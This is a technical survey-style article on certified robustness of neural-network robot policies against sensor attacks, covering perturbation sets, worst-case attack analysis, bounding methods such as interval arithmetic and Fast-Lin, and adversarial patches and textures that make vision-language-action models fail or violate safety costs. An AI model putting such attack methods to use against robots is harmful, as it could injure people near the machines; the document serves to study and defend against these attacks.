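# Learned robot policies under sensor attack: what safety can be guaranteed and what it costs in performance

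## Policies, attacked sensors and kinds of guarantee

Many robots now choose their actions with a trained neural network instead of hand-written rules. The network takes sensor readings as input and outputs a command, such as a change of heading or a torque at a joint. Small changes to the input, whether from an attacker or a faulty sensor, can drastically alter the output. Researchers in certified robustness try to prove a limit on the damage that any change below a stated size can do. Robots with such guarantees usually perform worse, because allowing for every such change makes them move more cautiously than they would otherwise need to.

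*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) describes a robot driving towards a goal while a pedestrian walks nearby. An attacker shifts the pedestrian's reported position by a small distance, so the spot where the pedestrian really is looks empty. The quickest way to the goal leads through that spot, so the network makes a decision that would be good if the reported position were correct, and the robot hits the pedestrian. The attacker need not touch the robot, because sensor messages often travel over software that does not protect them. Lütjens and colleagues add that a failing or noisy sensor can produce equally misleading readings by accident.

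### States, observations and rewards

The *true state* s is the actual state of the world, here the positions and speeds of the robot and the pedestrian. The *observation* is what the sensors report about it. The attack changes only the observation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model this formally. The attacker replaces s with a false state and the robot acts on the false state, but the next true state follows from s. They confine the attacker to a *perturbation set*, which contains the false states the attacker can report when the true state is s. Some such limit is necessary, because if the sensors could report anything, the robot would have no usable information about the true state. For the pedestrian, the set might contain every position within 20 centimetres of the real one. The number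 that fixes the set's size, here 20 centimetres, is the *attack limit*, usually written ε (epsilon).

A *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into an action. Engineers commonly train it by reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions, mostly in simulation, and receives a number called the *reward* after each step. In the pedestrian simulation the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Most formulas multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

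Much of the theory rests on the *Q-value*, the return to expect after taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | first state s, first action a ]

A deep Q-network is a neural network trained to predict this number for each available action, and the usual policy takes the action with the highest prediction. Proofs about Q-values nearly always concern these predictions, so they apply to the real return only to the extent that the predictions are accurate.

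Robots also work in a *closed loop*, in which each action changes the environment and with it the next observation. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) organise *Physical AI*, their survey of learned robot systems, around this cycle. A wrong action at one step changes where the robot is at the next, and it may then face a situation that was rare in training.

A high return without attack is poor evidence about the return under attack. Zhang and colleagues show this with a toy world of three states and two actions. The best policy without attack takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. An attacker can report the second state when the true state is the first, and the first state when the true state is the second or third. The policy then chooses the wrong action every time, and its return drops to zero. A policy that picks actions at random has a lower return without attack,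 but its return stays above zero under attack because it ignores the observation.

### Why acting differs from classifying an image

Most of the mathematics for proving robustness comes from image classification, where a network labels a picture. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) gives three reasons why this mathematics does not transfer directly to a robot.

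A classifier can warn that its label might change if the input were slightly different. A robot still has to act after such a warning, and even the action of stopping can do harm. Gao and colleagues note that a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over.

Mistakes also differ in severity. In the pedestrian simulation, the robot chooses among eleven headings, and of the ten that are not the best, some delay the robot briefly and others make it hit someone. The usual score for a classifier misses this difference because it counts every wrong label equally. A useful method therefore has to compare actions by their consequences, which is the purpose of the Q-value.

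The remaining difference from image classification is that a policy runs in a closed loop, so a wrong action affects the next observation. The Q-value accounts for the future to some extent, which Everett and colleagues call a first step. However, a Q-value learned from clean data assumes that every observation after the current one is correct, and an attacker who continues the attack violates that assumption. Such an attacker can also learn from what the robot has done so far and concentrate the attack on the moments when it does the most harm. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) gives the example of the video game Pong, where an attack matters when the ball is about to reach the paddle and hardly at all when it is flying away.

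### Four claims about a policy under attack

Someone who calls a policy "robust" may mean that it withstood the attacks they tried, that no perturbation in the allowed set can change its action, that its action is worse than the best one by at most a bounded amount, or that the robot never leaves a safe set of states. These claims need different evidence, and most of them do not imply one another.

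Testers measure how well a policy survives attacks by running one or more attack algorithms against it and recording the return. This can prove that a policy is weak but not that it is strong, because a better attack may exist. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a systematic review of certified robustness, explains that attacks overestimate robustness while proofs underestimate it. *SoK* appeared amid a series of defences that later attacks broke, and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that later attacks also broke earlier robust training methods in reinforcement learning.

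One can prove that an attack cannot change a policy's action. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines this guarantee for a single state by the largest limit such that no perturbation within it changes the action. The proof doesn't show that the action is safe, since the policy might hit a pedestrian even without an attack. When the proof succeeds at every step of an episode, the return under attack equals the clean return. Kumar and colleagues point out that when it fails at even one step, it gives no useful bound on the return, even if the action at that step hardly mattered.

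For commands that vary continuously, such as the motion of an arm, requiring exact agreement is usually too strict. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which studies large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motion, instead requires the command to stay within a tolerance of one computed with the attacked part of the image covered up. Its basic certificate covers only the current command, so any guarantee about a whole run requires combining such certificates.

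A bound on how much worse the action can be takes the cost of mistakes into account. Suppose a computation gives, for each action, a lower bound L and an upper bound U on its Q-value over all the states that the true one might be. Everett and colleagues then prove, for the action a that the robot takes and the best action a* at the true state s:

Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) ≤ (largest U of any action) − L(a)

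In an invented example, driving straight on has a Q-value between 0.2 and 0.9, depending on where the pedestrian really is, and swerving has one between 0.6 and 0.7. A robot that swerves loses at most 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 compared with the best action. This limit can be computed without knowing the true state or the best action, because the true state is in the set and the Q-value bounds hold for every state in it. The limit is called a *certificate of solution quality*, and CARRL, the algorithm that Everett and colleagues propose, provides one with each action.

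The weak point of this type of guarantee is the Q-value. Kumar and colleagues object that the guarantee covers the network's prediction but not the true reward. Everett and colleagues assume in their proofs that training has found the correct Q-values, and concede that in practice it will not find them exactly. Kumar and colleagues and Wu and colleagues therefore also seek a lower bound on the return of the whole episode, which is closer to what an operator wants to know.

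Even a lower bound on the return does not guarantee safety. With the rewards of the pedestrian simulation and no discounting, a robot can achieve an average return of at least 0.8 while colliding in 16 of every 100 episodes, if it reaches its goal in the other 84. How much safety such a bound implies depends on which events the reward counts and how heavily it weights them.

Whether a system stays in a safe set depends on its states, not on reward. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) gives the usual definition, in which a system is safe with respect to a set if, whenever it starts in the set, it stays there at all later times. Control engineers call this *forward invariance*. A robot can be within a position limit but moving too fast to stop before crossing it, so the safe set has to exclude some combinations of position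 and speed that do not yet break the limit.

Proving forward invariance requires a model of how the robot moves. Under attack, the proof must also account for error in the robot's estimate of its state, because the set is defined by the true state. Safety filters, which replace dangerous commands with safe ones, have to account for this error too. Forward invariance does not guarantee that the robot does anything useful, since a wheeled robot parked in a corner satisfies it indefinitely. Gao and colleagues mention a less obvious case, in which a robot stays within every force and speed limit while carrying a cup to a place the attacker chose.

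### Verified, certified, sound and complete

The literature does not use the terms "verified robust" and "certificate" consistently. Everett and colleagues explain their usage, which is sensible, in an appendix. A network is *verified robust* at an input if no perturbation in the set can change its decision. A *certificate* is information that lets an algorithm state how good its answer is, even when the best answer is unknown. A decision can have a certificate without being verified robust. In the example with the two headings, a small shift might change which heading the ordinary policy prefers, so nobody could verify its decision as robust. The bound of 0.3 on the loss from swerving would still hold.

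Other papers distinguish verification from certification differently. The same three engineers earlier used "verification" for computing the worst case exactly and "certification" for faster, approximate bounds. Li, Xie and Li use "certified robustness" for what would be "verified" under the appendix's definitions. In the broad sense that covers most of these uses, a certificate is a computed bound that holds for every attack in the perturbation set, provided that the stated assumptions hold. The term "certified" does not specify which quantity is bounded.

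The terms "sound" and "complete" have more settled meanings. A method is *sound* if every answer it gives is true. For example, a sound lower bound on a Q-value is never too high, though it may be far too low. A method is *complete* if it can also settle every case, so that whenever it fails to verify an input, a successful attack on that input exists. When an incomplete method fails, the user cannot tell whether the network is vulnerable or the bound was too loose to show otherwise.

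Completeness is hard to achieve because the exact problem is NP-complete for common types of network, so in practice the computing time can increase sharply as the network grows. A robot that decides many times a second generally has to use bounds that are sound but incomplete. Completeness is safer to give up than soundness, because a missing answer reduces performance, while a false one may cause an accident.

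Guarantees also differ in whether they depend on chance and, if so, where the randomness comes from. A *deterministic* guarantee always holds if its assumptions do. Some *statistical* guarantees rest on random samples drawn by the certifying algorithm, and they have a small chance of being wrong, say 0.1%. This randomness does not depend on the input, so an attacker cannot raise the chance of error above that level by choosing a particular input.

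Repeated trials are a much weaker basis for a guarantee. If a robot completes 20 independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. That bound applies only under conditions like those of the trials, and an attacker has no reason to keep to them. One system can combine types of guarantee. Lu and colleagues prove deterministically that at least one of their checks removes the attacked part of the image, and use statistics only to limit how often the system rejects a run with no attack.

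The perturbation set may itself be based on a probability. If a sensor's error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, Everett and colleagues suggest an attack limit of 2σ, which covers a single reading with about 95% confidence. But in an episode of 100 readings with independent errors, the chance that every reading stays within 2σ is below 1%. A bound that is deterministic inside the set therefore does not by itself give a strong guarantee for the whole episode.

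### A wider promise and a more cautious robot

Every guarantee against attacks covers only the perturbation set, which is a reason to make the set large. But as the set grows, the guaranteed value of each action, which is its worst case over the set, can only fall or stay the same. It tends to fall soonest for actions that depend on the pedestrian being in a particular place. In the example with invented numbers, a robot that goes by the lower bounds swerves, because the lower bound for swerving is 0.6 and the other is 0.2. If the sensor was right and the way was free, the robot has given up as much as 0.3 in value for protection it did not need. If the set is so large that the pedestrian could be anywhere between the robot and the goal, no heading towards the goal has an acceptable worst case.

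*Conservatism* is performance lost in this way. Part of it comes from loose bounds, which make the robot avoid outcomes that no perturbation in the set could produce, and better computation can reduce that part. The rest comes from the choice of the set, because the limit the defender assumes may differ from the real attacker's. An assumed limit that is too large makes the robot lose performance guarding against attacks that never happen, but if the limit is too small, the certificate does not apply to the real attack.

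Whether robustness must conflict with performance depends on which false states the attacker can report. Zhang and colleagues prove that there is not always a single policy that is best in every state against the strongest attacker. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, assume a more limited attacker, who can report only false states that have the same best action as the true one. The best policy without attack is then also the best policy under attack, so in principle robustness does not reduce performance, although they find that training methods have trouble reaching that policy. The attack on the pedestrian's position is outside this model. It works because the shifted position requires a different heading, and a robot that cannot tell the two positions apart has to choose one heading for both.

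## Describing the attack and testing the undefended policy

A certificate covers only the attacks in the perturbation set, so an engineer has to define that set before testing a policy or proving anything about it. Ideally, the set contains everything a real attacker could do to the sensors and little else. Commonly used sets differ in how closely they match this ideal, partly because researchers also choose them for ease of computation.

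### Small changes to many readings

A robot's observation mixes quantities in different units, such as metres, radians and newton-metres, and a single number cannot sensibly limit them all. Everett and colleagues therefore give each sensor channel its own limit and write the limits as a vector ε = (ε₁, …, εₙ). If the true state is s, the perturbation set contains every observation ŝ for which

‖ ( (ŝ₁ − s₁)/ε₁, …, (ŝₙ − sₙ)/εₙ ) ‖ₚ ≤ 1

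Each entry is the fraction of one channel's limit that the attacker uses. The attacker cannot change a channel whose limit is zero.

The number p determines how the fractions combine, and so the shape of the set. Under the ℓ∞ norm only the largest fraction counts, so the attacker can push every channel to its limit at once. For two channels, this set is a rectangle. Under the ℓ2 norm the squares of the fractions may add up to at most 1, which gives an ellipse. Under the ℓ1 norm the fractions themselves may add up to at most 1, which gives a diamond, and an attacker who pushes one channel to its limit cannot alter the others.

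The choice between an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ limit matters more as the number of channels grows. If an attacker can shift a pedestrian's reported position by up to 20 centimetres in any direction, the possible positions form a disc, which is an ℓ2 set. Limiting the shift in each coordinate to 20 centimetres instead gives a square, an ℓ∞ set, whose corners are 28 centimetres from the real position. With n channels, the corners are √n times as far away as the limit on each channel. For Humanoid, a simulated walking robot whose state has 376 numbers, that factor is about 19.

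An ℓ∞ set fits sensors with separate tolerances, or an attacker who can alter every message slightly without triggering a range check. An ℓ2 set fits a displacement in space. An ℓ1 set would fit an attacker who must divide limited effort among the channels, though physical examples are harder to find. All three exclude sensor dropouts, late readings and large changes to a single reading. They also include observations that make no physical sense, such as a position that advances while the reported speed is zero. A robot that could recognise these observations would not need to guard against them, so including them makes it more conservative than necessary.

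For images, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness range, which nobody would notice. This is a realistic limit for an intruder who has broken into the connection between the camera and the network, but not for an attacker using a printed sticker, who can change a few pixels completely but cannot control the rest.

### Limits over time

The engineer also has to decide how long the attack may go on. The limit can apply afresh at every time step, so that the change δₜ at each step t satisfies ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε. Alternatively, the attacker has one budget B for the whole episode:

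‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖² ≤ B²

With a budget of 20 centimetres over 100 steps, the attacker can shift the pedestrian by 20 centimetres at one step or by 2 centimetres at every step. Shifting the pedestrian by 20 centimetres at every step would require a budget of 2 metres. A guarantee against a 20-centimetre budget over all 100 steps therefore covers much weaker attacks than a guarantee against 20-centimetre shifts at every step.

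A per-step limit fits causes that persist, such as a misaligned sensor or malicious software in its driver. It somewhat overstates what the attacker can do, because it lets the reported position jump from one edge of the disc to the other between two readings, and a tracking filter might reject such a jump. An episode budget fits an attack that is limited in total over the episode, for example by a monitor that adds up suspicious deviations and raises an alarm at a threshold. It fits a sticker poorly, because a sticker works as well at the last step as at the first.

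### Stickers and captured sensors

The sticker has its own kind of perturbation set, in which the attacker controls a small part of the image completely. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, define it for *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), the large networks that map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. The attacked image is

x̃ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ patch

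Here x is the clean image, M is 1 at the pixels under the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The area of the patch must stay below a limit ρ, but it can have any colours, and its position and angle can change from frame to frame.

A threat model that limits how much of the image the attacker can change fits a printed pattern on a table or wall. It fits less well when the attacker paints an object that the robot handles, because the object fills more of the image as the camera gets closer and may exceed any area limit. A certificate computed frame by frame also covers a stronger attacker, who can print a new pattern for each frame, whereas a single printed pattern has to work in every frame.

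An attacker may instead take over whole sensors. The perturbation set contains every observation in which at most k of the n sensors are wrong, by any amount, and the defender does not know which ones. No policy can withstand this attack without redundant sensors. If three sensors measure the same distance and the attacker controls one, the median reading always lies within the range of the two uncompromised readings. The same holds for any number of sensors as long as the attacker controls fewer than half. The set leaves out attacks with a common cause, such as an intruder in the computer that receives all three readings. The ordinary small errors of the uncompromised sensors also need a separate limit.

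### Why sensor noise does not give an attack limit

Sensor noise doesn't limit an attacker, who chooses the error. Someone who can write a false position into a message can write one that is ten standard deviations off. Everett and colleagues suggest setting the limit at two standard deviations of the noise, which is convenient because the manufacturer's data sheet usually gives the figure. However, that figure only describes how often natural errors are small.

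Even if the attacker stays within two standard deviations of the noise, the attack behaves differently from noise. Averaging 100 independent readings reduces the standard deviation of the noise to a tenth but leaves a constant shift unchanged. An attacker can also set every channel to its most harmful value at once and keep it there, which independent noise practically never does.

A limit on attacks has to be based on what the attacker can do, for example the largest false reading that the robot's other checks would let through. Noise is then added to that limit. The defender decides separately how cautious its own assumed limit should be.

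### The attacker's best response

Zhang and colleagues use a *state-adversarial decision process* to determine the worst attack for a fixed perturbation set. It adds this set, written B(s) for the true state s, to the states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor of an ordinary Markov decision process. They assume that the attacker knows the policy and the true state, and that the false state depends only on the current true state.

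If the policy π stays fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary decision process too. The attacker's states are the true states, the available actions are the false states in B(s), and the reward is the robot's reward with its sign reversed. The value that remains for the robot under the best attack satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

As before, the action depends on ŝ and the next state on s. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying this equation repeatedly converges to the right values, and that a best attack always exists and need not be random. This makes it possible to compute the exact worst case when there are only a few states. For a neural network with continuous inputs, the minimum is too hard to compute exactly, so engineers rely on attack algorithms and bounds. If the attacker has a budget for the whole episode, the best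 attack also depends on how much of that budget is left.

### Why there may be no best policy

Finding the best policy is harder than finding the best attack. In an ordinary decision process, some policy is at least as good as every other from every starting state, and it needs neither memory nor randomness. Under attack, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state, and performing well may require memory or randomness.

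The toy world of three states shows how. The attacker may report any state in place of any other, and the discount factor is 0.99. Without attack, the best policy is worth 100 from every state, and under attack it is worth 0. Zhang and colleagues work out the alternatives:

| Policy under the best attack | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
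| Always action 2 | about 34 | 33 | about 33 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The other deterministic policies are worth 0 from every state, so no deterministic policy matches the coin from all three. The coin is not the best policy either, since always taking action 1 is worth more from states 2 and 3. A policy is worth 100 from those two states only if it takes action 1 every time. If it ever takes action 2 on seeing state 1, the attacker can report state 1 when the robot is in state 2 or 3 to trigger that action. So the policy must also take action 1 on seeing state 1, which makes it worth 0 when the robot starts in state 1.

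The designer has to decide which starting states matter. If all three are equally likely, always taking action 1 averages 67 and flipping the coin averages 50. The result covers only policies that react to the current observation. A robot with memory could compare what it sees now with what it saw and did before, but Zhang and colleagues leave such policies to further work.

They also prove a limit on the damage. It depends on how far a false state can shift the probabilities with which the policy picks its actions. They measure the shift by the *total variation distance* D, which is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no action in common. The largest loss of value from any starting state is then at most

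2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · R_max · D_max

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value and D_max is the largest shift over all states and all false states in their sets. The coin has D_max = 0 and loses nothing.

The bound is a very weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of D_max is 19,802, while no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if no attack can shift the action probabilities by more than about half a percentage point. For a deterministic policy, D_max is either 0 or 1, so the bound is useless if the attacker can change the action in even one state. It has mainly been used in training, to justify penalising policies whose actions change under small perturbations.

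### What an attack test can establish

The worst-case return lies between two numbers that engineers can obtain:

certified return ≤ worst-case return ≤ return under any attack tried

The certified and attacked scores are sometimes equal. For one specially trained network playing Pong, Zhang and colleagues verified that no change of up to 1/255 per pixel could alter any action in the test episodes, so both scores were 21, the maximum. More often the gap is wide, and the attacked score depends heavily on the tester's effort. The table gives the average returns Zhang and colleagues reported over 50 episodes for ordinary, undefended policies on three simulated robots. All attacks in a row have the same limit.

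| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Gradient of the existing value network | Largest change of action | Newly trained Q-network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3168 | 2915 | 1799 | 1505 | 779 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4620 | 4480 | 4589 | 4469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5271 | 5648 | 5495 | 1140 | 1036 |

The Walker2d policy can lose four fifths of its return, but a tester who had tried only the first three attacks would have concluded that it was barely affected. On all three robots, random noise is a poor substitute for an attack.

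Attacks differ in their objectives. The kind that needs the least computation calculates a gradient once to find which direction to move each channel, then moves each one to its limit. Everett and colleagues use such an attack to steer the robot towards the action with the lowest Q-value at the true state. A single step assumes that the network is close to linear within the set of allowed perturbations, and repeating smaller steps relaxes this assumption. But any attack that relies on Q-values needs them to be accurate. When they are wrong, the attack fails even against a weak policy.

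The attack that seeks the largest change of action does not use Q-values. However, a different action is not always worse, as the result for Walker2d suggests. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* that attacks designed only to change actions sometimes raised the return.

Learned attackers take the future into account. For the last column of the table, Zhang and colleagues trained a new Q-network on the finished policy and used it to guide the attack. A tester can also train a complete attacking policy by reinforcement learning, since the attacker's problem is an ordinary decision process. Such an attacker can take a step that does no immediate harm but leads the robot into trouble later. Training it takes much more computing, and if the training goes badly, the target looks robust even if it isn't.

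Oikarinen and colleagues propose a measure called *Greedy Worst-Case Reward* for policies with a fixed list of actions. It does not require a search for false observations. At each step, an algorithm computes lower and upper bounds on the network's output for each action over the perturbation set. An action remains possible if its upper bound is at least as high as the largest lower bound of any action. The simulated robot then takes the possible action that the network rates lowest at the true state. The score is the total reward at the end of the simulation.

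The greedy score is an estimate, not a certificate or the result of a real attack. It can be too low because loose bounds include actions that no attack could cause, and too high because the action that looks worst now may not lead to the worst episode. In a deterministic game, trying every sequence of possible actions would give a true lower bound, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Oikarinen and colleagues ran this full search on a test in the game Freeway that was small enough to make it feasible. The greedy score matched the search result at three attack limits. At two others, it matched in 37 of 40 episodes and was too high in the other three.

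Greedy Worst-Case Reward is most useful as a warning that a stronger attack may exist. One network trained for robustness with Zhang and colleagues' method scored 45,870 in the game RoadRunner without attack and 44,300 under a repeated gradient attack, but its Greedy Worst-Case Reward at the same perturbation limit was 0. Either a much better attack exists or the bounds are too loose to rule one out, and the high score under attack is not enough to tell which. A Greedy Worst-Case Reward of 0 is weaker evidence for networks without robust training, because the bounds are usually loose for them.

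### Attacks that raise the reward

All these tests look for a low return, so they can miss the attacks that matter most for safety. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studies robots that must collect as much reward as possible while keeping a separate *cost* below a threshold. The cost counts violations such as leaving a permitted area or driving too fast. In most such tasks, breaking the rules would earn more reward.

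Surprisingly, the proposed attack works by increasing the robot's reward. The attacked robot applies its trained policy to false states, so it is in effect following a different policy. If the trained policy earns the most reward of any policy that stays within the threshold, a policy that earns more must exceed the threshold. The attack also attracts little attention, because an operator who monitors the reward sees the robot doing unusually well.

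Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated robots in two tasks. In Run, the robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. In Circle, it earns reward for following a large circle but must stay within a smaller region. The figures are averages over five training runs with 50 episodes each.

| Task | Reward, clean | Reward, attacked | Cost, clean | Cost, attacked |
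|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 359 | 0 | 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 |

The cost rose in all six tasks. The reward rose in four, though its increase in Ant-Run was smaller than the spread between episodes. The reward fell sharply in Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, so an operator might well have noticed those attacks. The theoretical argument requires the reward to rise, so it doesn't apply to these two tasks, but the robots still broke the rules in both.

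By contrast, the attack that seeks the largest change in action lowered the reward but often had little effect on the cost. Liu and colleagues suggest that a robot that performs badly may stay away from the dangerous region. In Car-Circle, this attack was less effective than random noise at raising the cost. A safety test therefore has to measure violations directly and use attacks designed to cause them.

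They also explain why the best rule-abiding policies are so vulnerable. They prove that, in a slightly enlarged class of policies, the best one incurs exactly the permitted cost on average, so it has no margin. Training under attack restores some margin but lowers the clean reward. On Car-Run, it reduced the cost under attack from 184 to below 0.1, and the clean reward fell by about a tenth. On Car-Circle, the cost under attack fell from 89 to between 2 and 9, depending on the attack used in training, and the clean reward fell by almost 40%. These figures hold only for the attacks tried.

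### Measured damage to vision-language-action models

The robots in these simulations receive short lists of numbers, whereas VLAs receive camera images, so an attacker can interfere with them by placing a printed patch in the camera's view. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, tested this attack on OpenVLA, an openly available model that controls a robot arm. They used the four task suites of the simulated benchmark LIBERO, with ten tasks per suite and 50 trials per task, and placed the patch where it hid neither the robot nor the objects.

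Without a patch, 23.5% of the runs failed. With a patch of random noise, 28.3% failed, and with an optimised patch, 100% failed in all four suites. The presence of a coloured square therefore explains little of the increase. The attacker had computed the optimised patch on the model for one suite, and it also worked on the models for the other three. If the perturbation set includes this patch, no certificate could guarantee any success for an undefended model on these tasks, because the worst-case success rate is already known to be zero.

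Small errors in the commands can be enough to cause failure, because they accumulate in a closed loop. With one of the simpler attacks, the attacked parts of the command deviated by an average of 11% of the largest possible error, and 99.5% of the runs failed. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar sensitivity to random noise added directly to the commands of another VLA, π₀. Noise of 2.5% of the permitted range reduced its success rate to 52.4%, and at 5% it failed completely. The models tolerated noise in the camera images much better, which again shows that random tests reveal little about attacks.

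Wang and colleagues counted a run as failed if the arm did not finish within a time limit, so a failed run could mean that the arm hit something or only that it stalled. The average failure rate was over 99% when they attacked movement along any of the three axes, and 68% when they attacked only one of the arm's rotations, which the tasks hardly needed.

On a real arm with a fixed camera, the attack succeeded in just over 43% of 100 trials across three tasks. With so few trials, chance alone could shift that rate by about ten percentage points either way. The lower rate is only partly encouraging, because Wang and colleagues did not adapt the computed patch to the real scene. They also saw erratic movements that could have injured someone nearby.

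Keeping the model secret offers limited protection. Lu, Yu and colleagues give the attacker access to one substitute model and test the resulting patches elsewhere. They report that the patches also worked on other models, tasks and viewpoints, and on physical robots. They explain the transfer between models by similarities in how different VLAs represent images. A single linear map from the substitute's internal features accounted for about 65% of the variation in the target's.

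A flat patch is easy to spot, and its effect depends on the camera's angle. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead recolours the surface of the object that the robot has to handle, leaving its shape unchanged. It optimises the colours over many viewpoints and gives extra weight to moments when the scene changes quickly, such as the start of a grasp. The highest failure rate in tests in simulation and on a real robot was 96.7%. Ordinary colour changes and random noise caused far fewer failures.

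*UniTexture* (2026) uses a single texture, rather than one per task, to steer the robot towards actions the attacker chooses across many tasks. The texture also works on task suites and models that were not used to design it. An attacker could therefore prepare an object without knowing what someone will later ask the robot to do with it.

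## Bounding what a neural network can output

An attack test gives an upper limit on the worst-case return. A lower limit has to hold for every input in the perturbation set, which contains infinitely many inputs when sensor readings are continuous. Bounding methods therefore pass the whole set through the network at once and compute lower and upper bounds on each output that hold for every input in the set.

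The robot receives the observation but not the true state, so the bounds on the network's output must hold for every true state from which the attacker could have produced that observation. If the sensor reports a pedestrian 1.0 metre ahead and the attacker can change that distance by at most 0.3 metres, the true distance d is between 0.7 and 1.3 metres.

The basic methods are easiest to explain for networks of *ReLU* units. Such a unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). An invented network with two units and two actions is enough to show how the methods work:

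h₁ = ReLU(d − 0.9) and h₂ = ReLU(d − 0.5)

Q(go) = −0.2 + 2h₂ − h₁ and Q(turn) = 0.5 + 0.1h₂

At the reported distance, going on is worth 0.7 and turning 0.55, so the ordinary policy goes on.

### Interval arithmetic

The method that needs the least computation replaces each input and each unit's output with an interval. The lower limit of a weighted sum uses the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. The upper limit uses the opposite ends. A ReLU unit turns the interval [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. Calculating all the intervals takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

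In the example, d − 0.9 lies between −0.2 and 0.4, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.4. Likewise, h₂ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The limits for going on are then

−0.2 + 2 · 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 and −0.2 + 2 · 0.8 − 0 = 1.4

and those for turning are 0.52 and 0.58.

The limits for turning are exact, but the true range for going on is only 0.2 to 1.0. The lower limit of −0.2 combines h₂ = 0.2, which requires the pedestrian to be 0.7 metres away, with h₁ = 0.4, which requires 1.3 metres. Interval arithmetic ignores that both units depend on the same distance. Even with a small attack limit of 0.05 metres, where the network is linear over the whole set, the interval for going on is three times as wide as the true range. Intervals are still popular in training, where an algorithm computes bounds so often that speed matters more than tightness.

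### One line above and one below

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, bound each output by linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers, which preserves much of the lost information. Their algorithm, Fast-Lin, starts from limits l and u on each unit's weighted sum z. If l is positive, the unit is always active and outputs z. If u is negative, it is always inactive and outputs 0. Both cases are already linear. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is *undecided*, and Fast-Lin encloses it between two parallel lines:

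u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line has the same slope and passes through the kink at zero.

In the example, h₂ is always active and equals d − 0.5. The other unit is undecided, with l = −0.2 and u = 0.4, so the slope is 2/3:

2/3 · (d − 0.9) ≤ h₁ ≤ 2/3 · (d − 0.7)

Because h₁ has a negative weight in Q(go), the lower bound requires its upper line:

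Q(go) ≥ −0.2 + 2(d − 0.5) − 2/3 · (d − 0.7) = 4/3 · d − 0.733

This has a minimum of 0.2 at d = 0.7. The upper bound uses the lower line and is 4/3 · d − 0.6, which has a maximum of 1.13 at d = 1.3. The lower end of Fast-Lin's range is therefore exact, and the upper end is 0.13 too high.

In a deeper network, Fast-Lin works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer and replaces each unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight. Multiplying out gives a weighted sum of the units one layer earlier, and Fast-Lin repeats this until only the inputs are left. The lines in each layer depend on l and u, so Fast-Lin has to run the whole procedure for each layer in turn, starting with the first. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which computers do quickly.

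### The worst input in closed form

The result is a linear function A · s + Γ, where A has one coefficient for each sensor channel and Γ collects the constants. Finding its minimum over the perturbation set requires no search. Everett and colleagues derive the formula for a separate limit on each channel. If ŝ is the observation and p the norm that shapes the set, the minimum is

A · ŝ + Γ − ‖ (ε₁A₁, …, εₙAₙ) ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

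The derivation starts by dividing each channel's deviation by its limit, which turns the set into a ball of radius 1. The most a linear function can fall from its value at the center of this ball is the *dual norm* of its coefficients, and the dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm.

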